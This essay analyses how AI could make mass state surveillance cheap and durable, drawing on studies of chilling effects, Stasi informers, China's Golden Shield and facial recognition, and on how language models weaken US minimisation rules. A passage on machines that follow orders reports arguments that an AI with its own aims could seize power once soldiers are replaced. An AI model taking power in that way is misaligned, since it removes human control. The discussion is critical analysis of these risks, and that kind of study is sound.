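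A government would probably concentrate on fewer people. The same agents could follow 0.2–1.2% of China's population around the clock. The upper figure is about the same as the ratio of Stasi informers to East Germans. Cheaper models would raise the time available for each person in the country to more than three hours a day.

These projections depend on the supply of memory chips, and data centres may take longer to build. Other customers also want the hardware. Epoch AI's proxies suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, and in May Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports a later measurement of 4.6-fold annual growth in the capacity to run agents. A shortage would make surveillance more expensive, but a state can outbid companies for chips. Amodei points out that it could also seize data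 centres on its territory.

### Data, old databases and willing staff

A government can't analyse messages it can't collect, however many chips it has, so end-to-end encryption is a firmer limit on present AI than computing power. In-person conversations are also hard to collect. Amodei argues that the US Constitution would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation held in public, and that AI could transcribe them all and estimate the loyalties of most citizens. But the government would first have to install microphones on a great many street corners. Today's transcription software also struggles when the microphone is far away and other people are talking.

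Old databases pose a different problem because their records of the same person may not match. A tax office may have a Katherine O'Neill at one address, a phone company a K. Oneil at another, and a benefits office a third address from 2014. Someone has to decide whether they are the same woman. AI agents can write much of the software that connects the databases and judge likely matches, which should reduce the salary costs that earlier estimates left out. Amodei writes that some of the strongest engineers he knows now hand almost all their coding to AI.

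Mistakes would remain common at this scale. If the software attached a stranger's records to 1% of Americans' files, 3.4 million files would be wrong. An agency may also refuse to hand over its database, but a president or minister can often overrule it, which is the sort of policy choice Ball means.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, told Ball that individual rights survive for now "solely on the basis of the good fortune of incompetence". If he is right, the state's disorganisation is protecting people, alongside policy and limited budgets. Disorganisation will protect them less as AI agents get better at administrative work.

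The need for willing staff may last longer. Amodei argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that many people have limits to how inhumane they will be. Current AI removes much of the need for listeners, translators and analysts, who are the people most likely to know what an agency is doing and tell a journalist. If each person with inside knowledge independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, a leak within the year is almost certain with 5,000 such people (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%), but the chance falls to about 18% with 200.

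Current AI does much less to replace the people who use force. A model can put a name on an arrest list, but police officers still have to make the arrest and guards have to run the prison. Even in Xinjiang, where software selected many of the people to investigate, officials had to question them in person. A government therefore can't do much with a list of opponents if it loses the loyalty of its police.

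### What superintelligence would add

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Amodei's definition of powerful AI comes close to this, and current systems already meet parts of it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run in the AISI test lasted 42.6 hours, so AI can already work alone for more than a day on some tasks. In January, Amodei thought powerful AI could be only one or two years away, or considerably further off.

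Surveillance would probably change most in what a government could collect. If an AI could find new flaws in phones faster than manufacturers fixed them, and hide what it was doing, an agency could read the messages on millions of phones, and encryption would no longer force it to choose its targets. The agency could also use the phones as microphones instead of installing its own on street corners.

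Phone makers would presumably use strong AI to find and repair the flaws first. Amodei sees at least some hope that defence can keep up with attack in computer security, but only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. People in a dictatorship that controlled all the country's powerful AI would have to rely on protection from abroad, and the government could ban foreign phones and software.

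Superintelligence could also take over work that still needs loyal officials, such as running informers, coordinating databases and directing the police. Combined with the autonomous weapons that Amodei describes, it might replace many of the police, which could make such a government harder to remove.

Better reasoning would help less with people whose records contain no sign of what they think. Suppose 1,000 people look the same in every record, with similar jobs, friends, purchases and messages, and 300 of them privately oppose the government. Even an AI that reasoned perfectly could only estimate a 30% chance that each person was an opponent. If it listed all 1,000, it would be wrong about 700, and if it listed nobody, it would miss all 300 opponents.

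To do better, the government would need more evidence of what people think. It might get some by listening through their phones, or by having a persona befriend each of them and steer the conversation towards politics. Some would reveal their views, while others might suspect a trap and say what the government wanted to hear. The government also couldn't detect an opinion in people who have not yet formed one, or who will turn against it only after they see their neighbours do so.

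## What surveillance does to speech, trust and protest

Surveillance can change what people do even when the government can't tell what they think. Someone who believes the police may be reading their messages might avoid a subject, a friend or a march. If enough people do this, nobody learns how many of their neighbours also dislike the government. Researchers have looked for such effects in web traffic, surveys, arrest records and counts of protests. Most of this research concerns informers, cameras and official databases, so it offers only indirect evidence about software that reads private messages.

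### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

News of surveillance may make people cautious, so that they read less about subjects that might look suspicious. Penney (2016) tested this in *Chilling Effects* using 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as Hamas and nuclear enrichment, which matched terrorism keywords listed by the US Department of Homeland Security. After the Snowden disclosures of June 2013, the articles' average monthly views fell by nearly a fifth, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

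That comparison ignores any trend that was already under way, so Penney also fitted a line to the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014:

monthly views = starting level + *a* × months elapsed + *b* × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + *c* × months since the disclosures

Here *b* measures the sudden drop and *c* the change in trend. With all 48 articles, the drop was about a third of May's views, and the trend did not change significantly. The article on Hamas distorted this result. It normally had about 72,000 views a month, but had more than 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting. The evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding this article. Without it, the drop was about 24%, and monthly views, which had been growing by 41,000 each month, began to fall by 26,000 each month.

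Part of the drop had nothing to do with terrorism, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% that June. Views of articles about infrastructure fell by only 2%, and views of those about security agencies fell by 7% or 19%, depending on the method. Views of the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns fell by about 26%, 7 to 24 percentage points more than these comparison groups. Penney notes that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had found a 5% fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms.

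The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger. Penney could not tell which countries the readers lived in, or whether they read about the same subjects elsewhere. When 415 internet users rated how likely they would be to avoid these subjects if they knew the government was watching, the average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

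Still, reading these articles was legal, and there was little sign that anyone had been punished for it. If some people avoided them anyway, the effect could be much larger in a country where the police punish people for what they read. The readers were also reacting to news about surveillance. The NSA had collected data for years before most of them knew about it, so a secret system for reading messages would deter few people until it leaked or arrests made it obvious.

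### Whether people stay cautious

People may get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with national social surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant, but the effect faded, and reinforcing the surveillance did not make the effect last. Chen and Zhan think people first police themselves and watch one another, then get used to the surveillance and reassess the risk of disobeying.

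The research concerns everyday compliance, and people's readiness to join an opposition movement may follow a different pattern. People in an authoritarian country may also give pollsters safe answers, especially just after the government has installed a new surveillance system. But if the effect fades because people learn that disobedience seldom has consequences, a government could make it last longer by following up on disobedience more often. Language models would make it easier to find cases, though officers would still have to deal with them.

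### Informers and trust in East Germany

The Stasi's informers seem to have damaged trust long after they stopped reporting. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares parts of East Germany that had more informers with parts that had fewer. Because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that already had problems, the paper compares areas on either side of administrative borders, where people lived in similar conditions but different Stasi offices ran the informers. It also uses a statistical method that relies only on differences in informer numbers caused by how the Stasi was organised.

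Research on East Germany found that people in the more heavily watched areas trusted one another and institutions less, and that the difference persisted after reunification. A 2016 working paper by Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch also linked denser surveillance to less social activity, less self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

These comparisons cover areas with more and less surveillance, so they don't show how East Germany would have fared with none. The effect may also have come largely from betrayal, because an informer was often a friend or colleague. Software that reads messages involves no such betrayal. People might still trust the state or their phone company less, but they would have less reason to suspect their neighbours than they did under a system of informers.

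Digital surveillance could be easier for a government to sustain than in-person surveillance. The political scientist Xu Xu compared the two using an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in the Chinese city of Tianjin. According to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu found that both deter people from taking part in politics, and argued that digital surveillance can expand quickly without much public resistance because it is less intrusive.

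### Selective arrests and the Golden Shield

Surveillance can also change how a government treats its opponents. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that dictators often spend money on welfare for everyone because they don't know who their most determined opponents are. Welfare won't win these opponents over, but it may keep more moderate people from joining them. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them may be cheaper than paying for welfare.

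Suppose a county of 500,000 people, about the average in China, has 100 residents who would organise protests. Giving everyone an extra $20 in benefits would cost $10 million. If jailing one person cost $20,000, police who knew the organisers' names could jail all of them for only $2 million. But if only one suspect in 50 was an organiser, the police would have to jail 5,000 people to catch all 100, at a cost of $100 million. They might also provoke the protests they were trying to prevent.

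Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that began in 1998. Its first phase linked databases of residents to internet monitoring tools and to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Xu compared how spending changed in the roughly 40 prefectures (groups of counties) that had finished this phase by 2005 with how it changed in the roughly 280 that had not.

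In counties with the finished system, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4–12% more than elsewhere, depending on the statistical method. In one version of the analysis, the average county with the system spent about 29 million yuan more a year on security and about 31 million yuan less on welfare than it otherwise would have. Spending on education did not change significantly.

The second phase added street cameras, which the authorities installed in 660 pilot counties in three waves. The cameras led to about 0.1 more recorded political prisoners a year in each pilot county, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties, which Xu describes as almost a doubling. That is only about 60 more people a year across all the pilot counties, although the true number is probably higher because the data come from human rights groups' lists, which miss many cases. By 2017 the difference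 between pilot and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

The spending results are less certain than the percentages suggest. Security budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime, and the figures end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. Xu used police awards for excellent work on the project to identify which prefectures had finished. Police forces that won these awards might have increased their spending anyway, though the two groups' budgets had followed similar paths before 2005.

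In Xu's theory, a government lacks information about who is organising against it. Software that reads messages would give it more of that information, because it could identify organisers by what they write. In the example above, arrests cost less than welfare only if at least one in five suspects is really an organiser. The base-rate problem makes that precision hard to reach across a whole population.

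### Facial recognition and protest

Chinese police buy more facial recognition after unrest, and this seems to make later unrest less likely. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the press between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

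It is harder to show that these purchases reduce unrest, because police buy the most equipment where unrest is already common. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. When protests are happening elsewhere in China, some local weather conditions make unrest more likely. If facial recognition works, such weather should produce less unrest where the police own more of it. Leaving out smaller terms, they found:

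unrest = 0.92 × favourable weather − 0.23 × favourable weather × stock of police facial recognition

Where the police had an average stock of facial recognition technology, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not significantly reduce unrest, which suggests that the effect came from how the police used it.

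The main result is statistically fragile, since it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance in two of its four versions. It also relies on press reports to count unrest, so if police forces with more facial recognition were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it is. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone. They also warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

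*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, supports the main finding with a larger test. It compared the locations of 136,330 protests in China with those of cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved 200–400 metres away.

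The researchers' explanation is that visible cameras make people careful about where they protest, while facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. The result is still a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may also take other measures against protest. If early identification explains the result, reading people's messages could have a larger effect, because it might reveal an organiser before anyone gathers in front of a camera.

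Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some evidence that AI reduces a government's need for officers on the street.

### Protest under heavy surveillance

Still, surveillance does not stop protest altogether. The 136,330 protests took place in one of the most closely watched countries in the world. About 70,000 people marched against the government in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, despite the Stasi's heavy telephone tapping. By then, many East Germans could see that others shared their views, and the police could not arrest everyone who marched.

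Activists also learn to avoid surveillance. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of Ugandans protesting against an oil pipeline, reviews earlier research on how activists do this. Joining an organisation can make activists more visible to the state, but it also puts them in touch with people who know how to protect themselves. South African activists taught one another about the state's methods and built support networks. Activists in South Africa, Britain and Mauritius learned from those in other countries. Research of this kind probably overstates how well people cope, because activists who kept going are easier to find and interview than people who gave up or never joined.

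Some of these methods would work less well against software that reads people's messages. Changing the route of a march may help people avoid cameras, but it does little good if the software has read the messages where they agreed on the new route. Meeting in person and using encrypted messages would still help.

### Crime and the sense of safety

Surveillance also has benefits for the people it watches. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, particularly crime in public view. Cities might install more cameras because crime is rising, so the researchers used the presence of local camera makers to isolate differences in camera numbers that had other causes. This method works only if local camera makers do not affect crime in other ways, such as by creating jobs.

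*The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* links higher spending on cameras in China between 2013 and 2017 to a stronger sense of safety. The University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*, reports that locals felt safer but migrants did not.

The crime figures support installing cameras more strongly than they support using them to identify everybody. In the protest studies, cameras alone did not reduce the number of protests in a city, while facial recognition apparently did. A city might therefore get much of the reduction in crime without giving its police a tool for finding protest organisers. This is uncertain because some cameras in the crime study may have been connected to facial recognition.

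## Whether the loss of privacy could become a lasting catastrophe

Surveillance can make protest rarer without making a government permanent. East Germany's leaders lost power within weeks in 1989, although the Stasi was near its greatest size. The loss of privacy would become a lasting catastrophe only if a government could use surveillance to stay in power for generations, regardless of what its people wanted or what other crises it faced.

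### The argument in five steps

1. A government can read nearly everything its people say and write to one another.
2. It uses this to find opponents before they organise.
3. Machines replace the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse its orders.
4. The government also avoids the other things that bring governments down, such as coups, struggles over succession, economic failure and defeat in war.
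5. It therefore stays in power for a very long time, perhaps centuries.

Only the first two steps depend on surveillance alone. Surveillance also helps with the later steps, for example by exposing generals who are planning a coup, but a government that read every message could still fall if its soldiers refused to shoot. Replacing soldiers and police also takes autonomous weapons. To avoid defeat in war, the government would have to match its rivals' strength or control them. Propaganda could help at every step, since people who sincerely support the government need less watching.

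### Caplan on succession and outside rivals

*The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in a book on global catastrophic risks, examines why totalitarian governments have not lasted. Caplan uses the term for governments that try to remake how people think and behave. He writes that they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century but needed only a small part of this brutality to keep power.

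The worst periods were fairly short. Hitler's government lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In a summary of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky, and he thinks the answer depends on succession. A totalitarian system needs new leaders who still believe in it, but it also has to expose them to freer countries to avoid falling behind, and what they learn weakens their belief. He therefore most fears technology that solves the succession problem and a move towards world government, which would leave no freer country to compete with.

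AI surveillance might help a ruler choose an heir. A ruler who had read a minister's private messages for twenty years would know more about that minister than Stalin knew about his own ministers. But surveillance might not have kept out Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose through the Communist Party as a loyal member, because no system can detect opinions that a person has not yet formed. A ruler could instead leave power to an AI with fixed instructions, but that would require much more capable AI than reading messages does.

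North Korea fits Caplan's account badly. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union existed, and has twice passed power from father to son. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland but did not become a reformer. The government kept most of its people away from foreign influence and accepted the resulting poverty, while Chinese support and later nuclear weapons helped protect it. Totalitarian rule can therefore last for generations beside freer countries, even without AI.

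By October 1989, the East German government no longer had enough people willing to use force. Its security forces did not fire on the marchers in Leipzig, and the Soviet troops stationed in the country stayed in their barracks. The government would have learned more about its opponents from software that read every letter, but the software would not have made anyone willing to shoot them.

### Machines that follow orders

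Amodei thinks AI could remove this limit. He imagines millions or even billions of armed drones that could follow every citizen and suppress dissent. A government could combine them with surveillance, AI companions that shape people's opinions over years, and an AI strategist he calls a "virtual Bismarck". The claim about companions is the most speculative. He infers from people's attachment to today's chatbots, and from the delusions some have developed, that much stronger systems could brainwash many or most people.

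The Chinese Communist Party worries Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, most, followed by democracies with advanced AI, which he lists ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies on their own people, and he fears that leaders could get around these if a handful of people could operate the weapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, accuse Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win rules that would hurt its competitors. That is a reason to check Amodei's claims against other work, and researchers outside Anthropic have also raised his concern about the safeguards.

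*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, considers how a small group, or even one person, could seize a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might reveal the plot. The report identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the likeliest plotters, and includes established democracies among the countries at risk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that AI companies may use their internal systems to develop abilities normally found only in states, without the checks that democratic governments face.

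For now, governments still need people to carry out their orders. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, an October 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because those people can shirk, disobey or change sides. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that AI-driven street cameras in Iran did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The paper cites this as evidence of AI's limits, which it is, but it also shows how little a government needs AI while enough of its men are willing to shoot. If machines did the shooting, the government would not have to worry that its men might disobey or change sides.

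A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would have to trust the machines. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it easy for an AI with its own aims to take power, since few humans would be left to control it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because AI agents do not respond to punishment as people do. These risks might make a ruler hesitate, but they are less reassuring for the population, because an AI that overthrew a dictator would not necessarily free anyone.

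### Coups, economic failure and war

*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) notes that coups are common compared with other ways of removing an autocrat, because the inner circle is best placed to do it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in any year a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling to a coup, a 1% chance of falling to an uprising, and a 1% chance of falling to war or economic collapse. It then has an even chance of lasting about 17 years. If surveillance prevented every uprising, that period would rise to only about 23 years, and if it also halved the risk of a coup, to about 34. For the dictatorship to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the combined risk would have to stay below 0.07% a year.

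Surveillance should help rulers prevent coups, because plotters have to trust one another and a ruler can watch a few hundred generals and ministers much more closely than a whole population. But whoever runs the surveillance system will learn of any plot first, and could join it. To guard against this, a ruler might have two agencies watch each other, as dictators have done before, or rely on AI that reports directly to the ruler.

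A repressive government can survive severe economic failure. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, but the Communist Party stayed in power. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression leads to bad decisions. Repression reduces the immediate danger to a dictator but makes the consequences of losing power worse, so the dictator chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and they fail to prevent mistakes. Only some of those mistakes bring down the government. Amodei adds that ordinary people have political influence partly because the economy needs their work. If AI did most of that work, a strike would pose little threat to the government.

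War is the hardest threat for a totalitarian government to remove, since it depends on other countries. Some people expect nuclear weapons to deter any AI-enabled conquest, but Amodei is less sure, because strong AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. He also argues that a balance of power would protect countries only from each other, so several blocs could each repress their own people indefinitely, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Caplan is slightly more hopeful, because he thinks rivals can undermine a totalitarian government simply by being richer and freer. But rivals would have less influence if a closed country could keep up with them by using AI instead of sending its future leaders abroad.

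### Rulers who believe their own data

Dictators also make mistakes because people are afraid to tell them the truth. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make this worse. Rulers may try to use AI to learn what people think without the risks of elections or open debate. The data come from frightened people and from officials who want to please, so AI may confirm what the ruler already believes. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but people there can complain about the bias in public with some chance of success.

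Some evidence supports this. A study of Chinese censorship, whose abstract appears in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), found that censorship software became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people say what they really think, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

Officials also misuse the systems for their own purposes. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how such abuses add to public anger until the central government suddenly loosens its controls, as China did with its Covid rules that December after nationwide protests. They conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", no matter how good the AI is.

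But a government doesn't need a perfect police state to stay in power. China's government gave up its zero-Covid policy in 2022, detained some of the protesters and survived. The argument about false information is also weaker for private messages than for public posts. People who think nobody is listening say what they mean, so secret surveillance could give a ruler the honest information that fear normally hides. Once people learned about it, many would stop talking and the ruler would know less, but they would also find it harder to organise, which may help the ruler just as much.

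### AI for citizens, and the record of democracies

Citizens and rival states will also have AI. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that AI favours autocracies. An activist could use a language model to secure a phone, translate a leaflet or check whether a new member of a chat group is a fake persona. Amodei thinks any defence would need AI as powerful as the government's, but even with that, the activist would lack the state's records, data centres and police.

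Democracies have also run large surveillance systems without becoming dictatorships. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for about fourteen years. The presidency changed parties in that time, and Congress eventually ended the programme. This is good evidence that bulk collection alone does not end democracy. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the NSA could not read most of what it might have collected, and because courts, journalists and insiders such as Snowden were able to act against it.

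Those protections may not last. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites figures showing that in 2024 the average person's level of democracy had fallen back to its 1985 level, and autocracies outnumbered democracies 91 to 88. In the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way write that the United States has slid into "competitive authoritarianism", in which elections continue but those in power tilt them in their favour. They call the slide modest and reversible.

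Surveillance did not cause most of this decline. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes existing authoritarian practices cheaper and extends their reach, including in democracies, rather than creating new ones. An elected government that wanted to keep power could use a surveillance system it inherited to disrupt the opposition's organisers before each election. It would not need drones or a coup, and voters might still think they could remove it.

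### How likely it is

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. If the risk were the same in every century, that would be about 0.5% per century. He called the estimate guesswork, and made it well before today's large language models existed. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the risk of truly perpetual totalitarianism much lower, on the grounds that even most long-lasting forms would eventually end. It also points out that a totalitarian government would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change, and that none has come close. Amodei gives no probability.

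These figures are based on judgement rather than data. A commenter on *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* found surprisingly little written about the subject, even in the effective altruism movement, which often cites it as a danger. The five-step form still shows why the probability should be well below that of mass surveillance itself. If each of the first four steps had a 50% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

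The estimates also concern an extreme outcome. A single country could lose its freedom for two or three generations without a world government, as North Korea did. Such a loss would be severe and very hard to reverse for everyone living there, and AI could make it possible in countries richer and better connected than North Korea.

### Bostrom's case for more surveillance

Too little surveillance might also be catastrophic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions are white balls, which are beneficial, or grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

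Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Huemer (2020) projects past trends and has a similar worry that if technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper, and people can still misuse it, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything.

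Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that might prevent this. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck, and AI would interpret the recordings as they arrive. It would pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The $140 is about 90 times the earlier estimate for transcribing and reading a country's messages.

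Such a system would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction even if certain of being caught. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. A system that stopped 99% of them would miss 80. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 8,000, the system would need a chance of no more than about 1 in 76,000 of missing each person, if its errors were independent.

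Suppressing an opposition takes much less surveillance than preventing mass destruction, because an opposition has to recruit people and agree on plans, whereas someone working alone in a home laboratory need not tell anybody. A government that read most messages could cripple an opposition while missing many of its members. A state expanding its surveillance would therefore probably be able to entrench itself long before it could prevent mass destruction.

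*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development is not bound to continue. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* suggests that very good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with a biological black ball without mass surveillance. Bostrom's paper anticipates much of this, arguing that a few people would be enough if the weapon were destructive enough and that a vaccine protects against only some dangers. Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It offers a reason in favour but leaves open whether the reasons against outweigh it.

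A surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. To reduce this risk, he suggests a design that works only if several independent bodies agree. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. But the design protects people only while those bodies stay independent, and a government trying to seize power would have a strong reason to take them over first.

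Some black balls would also require strong global governance, because one country that refused to monitor its people could endanger everyone. Caplan considers uniting the world under one government the greater danger, and warns that exaggerated fears of disaster could be used to justify it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people could hardly escape a world state by moving elsewhere. Bostrom concedes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. The global governance he proposes to prevent mass destruction could also remove the outside rivals that, in Caplan's view, make totalitarian rule hard to sustain.

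### Harm without a dictatorship

Losing privacy could be a grave harm even in a country that kept its elections. Bostrom notes that anonymity would no longer protect people with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of life, and that everyone might become more guarded and conventional if they thought all their words were being recorded. A gay teenager in a hostile town or a woman planning to leave a violent husband may need secrecy from family and neighbours more than from the state. If the husband is a police officer with access to the surveillance system, she cannot safely ask anyone for help.

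Being watched can also make people dependent on someone else's goodwill. An official who can read a critic's medical history and old love letters has power over that critic, even without ever using that information. The critic has to hope that the official, and every later official with access, behaves well.

Effective surveillance would also have benefits. Bostrom expects it to reduce crime and perhaps help strangers trust one another, and some people would willingly give up a good deal of privacy for that. But people who differ from the majority would suffer most of the harm, while someone whose opinions and private life are entirely conventional would lose little and gain some safety.

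Whether the loss of privacy amounts to a catastrophe depends partly on whether people could undo it. A democracy can repeal a surveillance law, as Congress partly did in 2015, and people can start speaking freely again. Taking back what others have already learned is much harder. A new law may protect future messages, but copies of old ones may still exist in another agency, in another country or with a company that bought them.

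## Rules on searching stored data, and how language models weaken them

Once an agency holds people's messages, rules can still limit who reads them, whose names it passes on and when it must delete them. American agencies call these minimisation rules. They matter most when agencies incidentally collect Americans' messages under Section 702. The executive branch writes its own, generally looser rules for interception abroad under Executive Order 12333, and no court reviews them.

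Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argued on Just Security in July 2026 that language models weaken the rules on retention, masking and searching. No agency appears to have published a reply. It is also unclear how far agencies already use language models on this data, because any analysis by the surveillance court is classified. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a law review article, agencies redact most descriptions of their search software, but it probably closely resembles a search engine enhanced with a language model.

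### Deleting data after five years

Agencies generally have to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years. They may keep it longer if a senior official states in writing that it serves an authorised foreign intelligence purpose. The limit protects people mainly because staff never read most of what they collect.

A language model could read all of it and draft a reason for keeping each message. If it recommended keeping a million messages, an official checking one a minute, eight hours a day and 240 days a year, would need almost nine years to review them. Officials would probably approve the recommendations in large batches instead. Just Security adds that analysts may mark more material as potentially useful simply because a model might later find a connection in it.

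The same software could find and delete early those of Americans' messages that have no intelligence value, a job that would take far too many people to do by hand. The five-year rule does not require early deletion, and an agency that hopes to learn more from its data has little reason to do it voluntarily.

### Hiding names in reports

When an agency circulates an intelligence report, it usually replaces an American's name with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report, and that agency decides whether the reader needs the name and records its decision.

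Suppose a report describes USP1 as a heart surgeon in Toledo who chairs a mosque's building committee and has a brother in Amman. A model with web search might name the surgeon within minutes, without anyone requesting the name. In Li, Wen and Li's tests, about half or more of the interviewees could still be identified after names were masked, though an agent had already traced these interviewees once. An officer may act on a guess without confirming it, for example by using it to choose which database to search next.

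Agencies could remove more of the clues, but a report without the surgeon's job, town and brother might be useless. Masking also doesn't hide names from analysts who can open the original messages. The rules on searching are the main restriction on those analysts.

### Searching for Americans

Agencies define a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve raw Section 702 data, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Every query must have a foreign intelligence purpose, have a specific factual reason to expect relevant results, and avoid retrieving unnecessary information.

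Stricter rules apply when a search term, such as a name or an email address, is likely to identify a particular American. The agency has to record the term. At the FBI, the person searching must also write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before running the search.

The question "Who is organising the protest in Columbus?" names no American, but a model that searches by meaning could return an organiser's messages. An AI agent could then run further searches that no human typed. Just Security concludes that a model can evade the limits on access to particular Americans' information "by accessing all Americans' information".

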